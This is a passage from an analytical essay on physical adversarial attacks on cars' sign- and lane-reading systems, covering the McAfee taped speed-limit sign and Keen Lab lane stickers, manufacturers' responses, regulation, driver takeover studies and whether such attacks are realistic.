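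The US regulator, NHTSA, is more explicit. In *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), it asks manufacturers to consider "road sign modification" alongside false GPS signals, jammed radar and blinded cameras. It cites McAfee's work on sign modification and Keen Security Lab's on false detections by machine learning. The draft joined the items with "or", which NHTSA changed to "and" after a trucking association objected that manufacturers might choose only one. The guidance is voluntary. UN Regulation 155 can bind manufacturers, but it doesn't name altered signs. The United States also isn't party to the agreement behind that regulation and doesn't approve vehicle types in advance.

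### Tesla on the lane stickers

Keen Security Lab's March 2019 report described the lane stickers, the remote steering attack and a trick that set off the automatic wipers. In a statement quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, Tesla called the steering attack the "primary vulnerability" and said updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed it before the lab reported it. Tesla classed the other findings separately because they depended on someone having "artificially altered" the surroundings.

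Tesla said the stickers were "not a realistic concern" because the driver can override Autopilot at any time. The version of the statement in Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* adds that the driver "should be prepared to do so at all times". Tesla's answer about the wipers was easier to defend, because the lab had shown the car a picture on a television in front of the windscreen, which drivers are unlikely to encounter, and wiping a dry windscreen does little harm.

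Tesla also said that the report "isn't eligible for an award" from its bug bounty, which paid up to $15,000 at the time, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. This is weaker evidence about Tesla's view of physical attacks than it looks, because the decision applied to the whole report, including the steering flaw that Tesla had already repaired, and the published statements don't link it to the stickers.

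Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, defended Tesla on different grounds. He told FreightWaves that the stickers were neither a bug nor a hardware limitation but "more akin to a booby trap", and that it would be extremely hard to say where a carmaker's duty to resist such interference ends. He still thought the findings might justify some improvements by Tesla. Dans is right that no manufacturer can protect a car from everything people might do to a road. Nails, for example, would damage any car, whoever was driving. But a human driver would have crossed Keen Lab's junction without trouble. A workable limit is to hold carmakers responsible for alterations that mislead their systems but wouldn't mislead a careful driver.

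It doesn't help Tesla much either that nobody had touched the car's software. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, said of the McAfee tests, in an interview that Beene reports, that an attacker doesn't need access to the system because "you just have to access the world that we're in".

### Tesla and Mobileye on the tape

McAfee told Tesla about the taped speed-limit sign on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. It published its findings on 19 February 2020, well after the 90 days' notice set by its policy. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither expressed any plan to address the problem on the existing platform. Mobileye added that more recent versions of its camera handled such cases.

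MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reports a firmer version of Tesla's position, that it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Steve Povolny of McAfee pointed out that owners couldn't upgrade those cars to the newer hardware. Even without a new camera, a software update could presumably have addressed the problem by making the cruise control ask the driver to confirm any large increase in speed.

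Mobileye said publicly that a person could also misread the altered sign, that its system was meant to assist a driver and not to drive the car, and that autonomous vehicles would have maps and other data to back up the camera. The last claim is about other products and doesn't help the owner of a 2016 Tesla. Mobileye later launched a camera-only speed assistance system for the European market, so it evidently did not consider this backup necessary for driver assistance.

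The claim about assistance is true of the camera but leaves out how Tesla used it. Mobileye supplied a reading and Tesla connected it to the accelerator, so each company could describe its own part as reasonable. UN Regulation 155 now requires the vehicle manufacturer to manage risks from its suppliers, so Tesla would be responsible for the combined system.

Even McAfee said the tape posed no serious risk to motorists, and Povolny thought a real-world attack "quite improbable" until cars were truly autonomous. These are decent reasons to give a repair low priority, but not to deny that there is a weakness.

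### If a person could misread it too

Mobileye's defence that some people would also read this sign as 85 is doubtful. Stumpf reports that McAfee looked for alterations that left the sign easy for people to read as 35, and Jalopnik's writer thought no sober person with normal sight would be fooled. Neither is a test with drivers, though, so Mobileye could still be right.

The defence that a driver could also misread the sign works only if drivers and cameras misread it at similar rates, because almost any sign will fool somebody. In McAfee's tests, the camera misread the sign in 58% of passes. If 5% of drivers misread it (an invented figure), then out of 1,000 passing cars, 50 drivers and 580 cameras would get it wrong.

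Even if drivers and cameras misread the altered sign at equal rates, that wouldn't settle the matter, because speed assistance exists partly to catch limits that drivers miss or misread. A camera that fails on the same signs as the driver gives no protection where the driver needs it most. Equal rates would show that the tape had produced a forged sign, which better vision can't detect. The remedy would then be a map or some other check, and the carmaker would still have to decide whether to add one.

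Mobileye used a different standard in an earlier dispute over speed-limit signs that researchers projected from a drone. In a call described in Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, its executives said they counted an input as spoofing only if a human wouldn't be expected to recognise it as an attack. They saw no exploit, vulnerability or flaw in the projections. By that definition, the taped sign is a good candidate for spoofing, because many people who saw it didn't notice that anyone had altered it. For the taped sign, however, Mobileye argued that people would misread it. Under both standards together, an alteration would count only if people overlooked it and still read the sign correctly, which is what McAfee had tried to achieve.

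### If the driver can override

Tesla described the driver's duty at Level 2 accurately, but its defence leaves open whether the driver has time to react. Suppose a car takes over at 35 mph and accelerates towards 85 mph at 2 m/s², a moderate rate. It reaches 41 mph after 1.35 seconds, the longest reaction time that Jing and colleagues cite, and 46 mph after 2.5 seconds, the figure Sato and colleagues use. An attentive driver can brake long before 85 mph, but has much less time to correct a swerve like the one at the crossroads. The defence is therefore stronger for the tape attack than for the sticker attack, but Tesla used it for the stickers.

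It also assumes that drivers pay attention. NHTSA later found that Tesla's attention checks were too weak and that misuse was foreseeable, which is strong evidence against relying on this assumption. Even if drivers have a duty to be ready "at all times", ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to plan for how they can be expected to behave.

McAfee says the car sped up autonomously, though the driver had double-tapped the lever to make it adopt the speed limit. The car adopted 85 mph on a 35 mph road. The driver is responsible for noticing and braking, but not for the wrong limit, just as a driver who can correct a car that pulls to the left isn't responsible for its steering fault. If the driver's ability to override the system excused its errors, no error in a Level 2 system could be a defect, and Tesla's December 2023 recall of Autopilot would make no sense.

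### Five names for four cars

Wang and colleagues reached an agreement with the manufacturers when they disclosed their tests of hiding attacks. Their paper, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, lists five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and the Hyundai Tucson from 2024. They tested four of these and report the results under the labels C1 to C4. The attacks fooled only C2, and they told its manufacturer about the two patterns that worked.

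There is a good argument for withholding the models' names. The team promised to publish its code and data, so naming C2 would have told attackers which pattern to use on which car. But withholding the names leaves all five models under suspicion, including three that resisted every attack and one that nobody tested. Buyers can't tell which models did well, and the makers of those models get no credit.

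It also makes one of the paper's claims impossible to check. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts the total sales of all five brands, including the untested one. The other four account for about 19% if the untested brand was Toyota, and about 30% if it was Mazda. Even these shares assume that every model of a brand reads signs the same way, so "at least" is wrong.

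McAfee did the opposite and made the cars, the camera and the dates public. An agreement to keep the names secret for a fixed period would fall between the two approaches. It would give the manufacturer time to prepare an update and then let others test whether the update worked.

### What changed after the disclosures

Few changes can be traced to the disclosures. Mobileye's newer camera was already in a 2020 car a few months after Mobileye heard from McAfee, so Mobileye had almost certainly designed it before the disclosure. There appears to have been no public fix or recall for the taped sign, the lane stickers or the two patterns that fooled C2. The clearest evidence of the disclosures' influence is in NHTSA's 2022 guidance.

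A European carmaker would now find it harder to ignore vulnerabilities in an old platform. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring for as long as vehicles of an approved type remain in use, and to deal within a reasonable time with vulnerabilities that need a response. But the manufacturer is the first to judge which vulnerabilities need one. Approval authorities test only a sample of its security measures and focus on the risks it rated high, so they may pay little attention to altered signs if it rated that risk low.

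The manufacturer reports on attacks and countermeasures to the authority at least once a year, but car owners don't receive these reports. The regulation also lets manufacturers keep technical know-how in their approval documents confidential. Buyers of new cars in Europe can therefore be sure that the manufacturer had to assess cybersecurity risks, but they can't be sure that it considered attacks such as putting tape on a speed-limit sign.

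## Whether the demonstrations reflect real roads

The argument that these attacks endanger road users depends on six premises:

1. Someone can alter a sign or a road without anyone noticing.
2. The alteration works at real speeds, from real angles and in real light.
3. It works on cars now in use.
4. The car acts on the error instead of only displaying it.
5. Neither the driver nor a cross-check corrects the error in time.
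6. An attacker would choose this method over simpler sabotage.

All six have to hold for the same car at the same place, but the evidence for them comes from different cars. McAfee's tape made a Tesla accelerate, but the car dated from 2016 and the driver had to double-tap a lever first. Harman's patterns worked at up to 70 km/h, but Harman reported no effect on the car's speed. An attack that worked at up to 70 km/h and also made the car accelerate would be alarming, but nobody has demonstrated one.

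### Altering a sign or a road unnoticed

Road signs are easy to tamper with. Auto24's *Идеальный подлог* reports that someone put up a convincing fake 70 km/h sign in the German town of Haldensleben, and a mobile speed camera caught about 400 drivers as a result. The authorities cancelled the fines because the police couldn't establish when the sign had appeared. Passers-by would have even less reason to report a few stickers that leave a sign readable than an entirely fake sign.

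Attacks on the road surface are harder to carry out than attacks on signs. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that altering a traffic lane is illegal and that the attacker has to work in the middle of the road, so their patch is practical only if laying it passes for road work. Their user study supports the claim that the finished patch looks inconspicuous to drivers, but it doesn't test whether someone could lay one without being challenged, which is probably the riskier part.

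### Speed, angle and light

The main tests on production cars took place under these conditions:

| Year | Test | Speed | Site | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Harman, altered speed limits | 30–70 km/h | Desert test track | About 40% of the printed signs caused a misreading or a freeze |
| 2020 | McAfee, taped speed limit | Slow approach, then up to about 50 mph | – | Camera read 85 for 35 in 25 of 43 tests |
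| 2021 | Keen Security Lab, stickers on the road | Over 40 km/h on average | Crossroads | Car swerved into the oncoming lane |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues, hidden signs | 5 mph | Rooftop car park | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| 2025 | Ma and colleagues, false signs | – | Outdoors in sun | False sign displayed in 97% of passes |

Harman's laps are the best evidence that an altered sign can work at ordinary speeds. The car park test was much slower, and at low speed it is harder to hide a real sign but easier to get the system to register a false one.

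The narrow range of lighting tested is a bigger gap. Wang and colleagues tested only between 1 and 4 pm, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Harman and Ma's team also tested their cars in daylight, and daytime results don't reliably predict what happens after dark.

Wang and colleagues made only three runs per car because they had to drive past each sign, circle back and change the patterns by hand, which took more than two hours for 14 signs. They estimate that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. They also asked the teams behind two earlier car tests, including the one by Jia and colleagues, and learned that both had tried each attack only once.

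The evidence therefore supports the second premise well for one unnamed car in daylight, and makes it plausible for some other cars. Few tests have covered rain, darkness or motorway speeds.

### Which cars would respond

Both patterns that worked for Wang and colleagues fooled the same car, C2, whose brand is one of five possibilities. Sales give a rough idea of how many cars such a pattern could affect. Of the roughly 15.6 million vehicles sold in the United States in 2023, each of the five brands accounted for between 2.3% (Mazda) and 12.1% (Toyota). Even if every car of C2's brand had the same weakness, about 88% or more of that year's cars would be other brands. Some of those might share the weakness, for example if they used the same supplier's camera, but nobody has shown that they do. An attacker who places such a pattern beside a public road therefore can't assume that the next car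 will respond.

"Cars now in use" also includes older models. Tesla and Mobileye expressed no plan to fix the taped-sign weakness on the older platform, so any of those cars still on the road may have it. Almost no published tests measure how the newest end-to-end systems respond to a physical pattern. The premise is true of some cars, but there isn't enough evidence to give a figure for the whole fleet.

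### What the car does with the error

For lane centring, this premise needs little defence. The function exists to steer, and Keen Lab's Tesla steered by the false line.

In the sign-reading tests on C2, an attack succeeded if the stop-sign symbol failed to appear on the display. A driver could still read the sign itself through the windscreen. Unless the car also stops for signs by itself, the attack removes a reminder and leaves the driver with the same information as in a car without the function. A driver who relies on the reminder might still miss the sign.

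False signs and wrong speed limits have more effect if the car brakes or accelerates in response. Whether it does depends on the make and the settings, and in McAfee's demonstration the driver also had to tap a lever.

### How quickly drivers take over

Sato and colleagues assumed that drivers need 2.5 seconds to react, and their simulated patches moved the car to the lane line in about 0.9 seconds. Attentive drivers react in less than 2.5 seconds, but often not fast enough to stay in the lane.

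The most realistic evidence comes from a BMW study, *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, in which Witt, Raisch and colleagues put 20 people in a modified car on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. A safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift towards the hard shoulder twice, once with a warning and once without. The 18 drivers with usable video began to steer between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds after the drift began. All of them kept control, although several put a wheel over the line and the safety driver sometimes helped to steady the car after a driver overreacted.

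This is good evidence that a supervising driver can be of some use. But the test conditions were close to a best case, because the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive, traffic was light and the shoulder was clear. In interviews afterwards, eight of the 18 participants said the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving.

In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a winding road to see how lane centring fails in tight bends, then reproduced the failure in a simulator. In the simulator, all 31 drivers who had the system switched on ended up in the oncoming lane, with another vehicle approaching, and stayed there for 1.91 seconds on average. The warning appeared about a third of a second after the car began to cross the centre line.

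The two studies' measurements are closer than their conclusions. In the simulator, drivers took an average of 0.37 seconds to start moving their hands and another 0.44 seconds to begin steering, and the total of about 0.8 seconds is in the middle of BMW's range. The difference is that Paula's team started timing when the car reached the centre line. Until then the drivers saw a car taking a bend more or less normally and had no clear reason to interfere. Paula's drivers also had oncoming traffic beyond the line, where BMW's had an empty shoulder.

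A false lane line could create the same problem, since the car follows it smoothly and appears to be working normally. Even an attentive driver who reacts in under a second can be too late if the first clear sign of trouble is the car crossing into the wrong lane.

### Distraction and slower failures

Distraction makes this worse. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) exposed 30 drivers to 12 failures each in a motorway simulator. In each failure, lane centring and cruise control switched off, the only alert was a changed symbol on the dashboard, and the car began to drift very slightly. The drivers had to watch the road and read out words on roadside message boards, and in half of the failures they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen.

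Drivers took over after about 1.5 seconds without the touchscreen task and 2.2 seconds with it. (The results section swaps these two averages, but the abstract and the rest of the argument make the correct order clear.) The centre of the car left its lane in 50 of 356 usable cases, 35 of them during the touchscreen task. This happened in roughly 20% of cases with the task and 8% of cases without it.

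Drivers on a real road would probably do worse, because these drivers knew that failures were coming. Their average time fell from 2.2 seconds for the first failure to 1.6 seconds for the third.

A single reaction time is also misleading, because drivers respond faster when the car goes wrong faster. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, made a simulated car leave its course in a bend at many different rates. They note that a real car could do this if it started following the wrong marking. For drivers with no other task, the average result was:

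time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

The time available is the number of seconds before the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. With 5 seconds available, the average driver takes over after 2.9 seconds, with 2.1 seconds left. With 3 seconds available, the average driver takes over sooner, after 1.6 seconds, but has only 1.4 seconds left. A memory task that involved only listening cut the remaining time by about another 0.1 seconds.

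The formula doesn't work for an attack as fast as the Dirty Road Patch. With 0.9 seconds available, it gives a driver reaction time of a quarter of a second, but Paula and colleagues give 0.6 to 1.2 seconds as the normal range for an urgent steering reaction in manual driving. The formula is more useful for slower errors, such as a false line that gradually leads the car away.

Drivers left the road in only nine trials (0.25%). However, a fault occurred in every 15-second trial, so they had good reason to stay alert. Mole and colleagues used their results to model plausible failures outside the experiment and predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes. The rare failures in the simulator therefore do not show that drivers will nearly always catch an error after an hour of uneventful motorway driving.

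In a second test by Paula and colleagues, the simulated car braked hard for no reason with a lorry behind it. Drivers could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator, and 25 of 32 did not do so before the car stopped. Seven of those 25 pressed the brake instead. Half of the participants had read instructions explaining what to do, but this made no significant difference. A false stop sign might cause gentler braking, but the result suggests that drivers may not override a car even when they can.

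Technical cross-checks don't reliably protect against these attacks. Some carmakers use the map mainly to fill gaps in the camera's readings rather than to check them, and the Camry's emergency braking never activated in Sato's test.

The fifth premise is strongest for lane attacks that act quickly and for distracted drivers. It is weak for a wrong speed limit, because an attentive driver usually has several seconds before the car is going dangerously fast.

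### Robotaxis with nobody to take over

A robotaxi has no driver to correct an error, so it can rely only on its own checks and any help from the company that runs it. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. One passenger on Highway 101 near San Francisco said the car "went through the cones and then sped up" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026).

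These errors show how removing the driver affects the fifth premise. A person at the wheel would probably have braked at the cones, while the passenger could only watch. No attacker caused the errors, and they don't show that a sticker or patch would fool a Waymo.

The same change makes hidden stop signs more serious. In a car with driver assistance, the driver can still see the sign. In a robotaxi, a map or another sensor has to supply the information when the camera misses a sign. But a company that operates its own fleet can correct every car at once, which is much harder when thousands of owners have different models and software versions. None of the car tests in the table involved a robotaxi, so there is no comparable evidence of how well one would resist these attacks.

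### Simpler ways to cause a crash

Just before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-olds in Hillsborough County, Florida, drove through a junction where the stop sign was lying on the ground, and a lorry hit their car and killed them. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, a jury convicted three other young people of manslaughter for pulling the sign out, and a judge sentenced each to 15 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that it was believed to be the first multiple manslaughter conviction in the United States for vandalising a traffic sign.

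An appeal court reversed the convictions in March 2001 because of improper remarks by the prosecution, and prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges that May. Who or what brought the sign down is still in dispute. The three defendants admitted stealing other signs but denied touching this one. A defence expert thought something had pushed it over, and a witness had seen a lorry reversing towards it the day before the crash.

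In a comparison with adversarial attacks, the cause of the sign's fall matters less than its effect. A missing stop sign can kill people in any car. Removing one requires no surrogate model, printed pattern or knowledge of the camera, and it also works at night, when the deaths occurred. Several witnesses said the sign had already been down for days, so even this visible change may have gone uncorrected that long.

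The case also shows that sign theft can have an ordinary motive. The defendants had taken about 20 signs "for a rush", one of them was quoted as saying in The Spokesman-Review, and the judge did not believe that they had meant to kill anyone. One group's thefts don't show how common sign theft is nationally, but people who steal or damage signs for fun don't need an attack that affects only certain cameras.

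People with a grudge against automated cars, who might seem more likely to use perception attacks, can trap a car with a few traffic cones that it reads correctly. In Denver, a man has been stopping Waymo robotaxis with his own car, surrounding them with cones and throwing eggs at them. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, explains that the cars treat the cones as marking an area they must not enter. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports that police link the man to about 30 eggings since September but aren't sure they can charge him with a crime.

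An adversarial pattern has one real advantage over removing a stop sign, in that it could affect one make of car and leave other traffic alone. A missing sign endangers everyone, and any driver who knows the junction may report it. A selective attack might appeal to someone who wants to discredit a manufacturer, or to cause a crash that looks like a software fault. This is a narrower group than people who want to cause harm on a road, and they would still have to solve the problems of transfer, timing and the driver's response.

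The sixth premise is the weakest of the six if the attackers are ordinary vandals, but it is at least plausible for an attacker who cares which car crashes.

### The record of malicious use

A limited search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial sign or road patch on a public road. The Haldensleben sign was a forgery and the Denver cones were real, so neither counts as such a case.

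That is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it can't prove that none has happened. If a car misread an altered sign and crashed, the crash would look much like one caused by a natural misreading. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the car's records and an examination of the sign before a road crew replaced it or the weather removed the stickers. An attack that only changed a number on a display would probably leave no record.

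### Finding a weakness before someone uses it

Researchers can reply that the lack of attacks is no reason to delay fixing flaws. In the conclusion of its 2019 report, quoted by FreightWaves, Keen Security Lab wrote that it hoped manufacturers would pay attention to "the potential product defects exposed by these tests". The lab had earlier helped Tesla correct a flaw that could have let an outsider apply a car's brakes remotely, and waiting for a crash before fixing it would have been hard to defend.

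The comparison is fair up to a point, but a weakness can exist even if nobody wants to exploit it, and motives can change faster than cars do. A manufacturer may need years to design a better camera system, while the cars it has already sold remain on the road. Several of the reassuring answers also depend on a driver, and the growing number of robotaxis have none.

This is a sound reason to test production cars, report the results privately to the makers first, and publish enough for others to check whether a fix works. Such tests need care. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept their patterns where they could not be seen from public roads. The reply is also a good reason to adopt cheap safeguards that help against natural errors too, such as asking the driver to confirm a large jump in the speed limit.

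A car that fails on a test track has a weakness, but the number of people likely to be hurt depends on how many cars share it, what those cars do next and whether anyone chooses to exploit it. A demonstrated weakness also does not justify every defence regardless of its side effects. A filter that blocks every adversarial pattern but misses genuine stop signs would expose drivers to a common danger to protect them from one with no confirmed victims.
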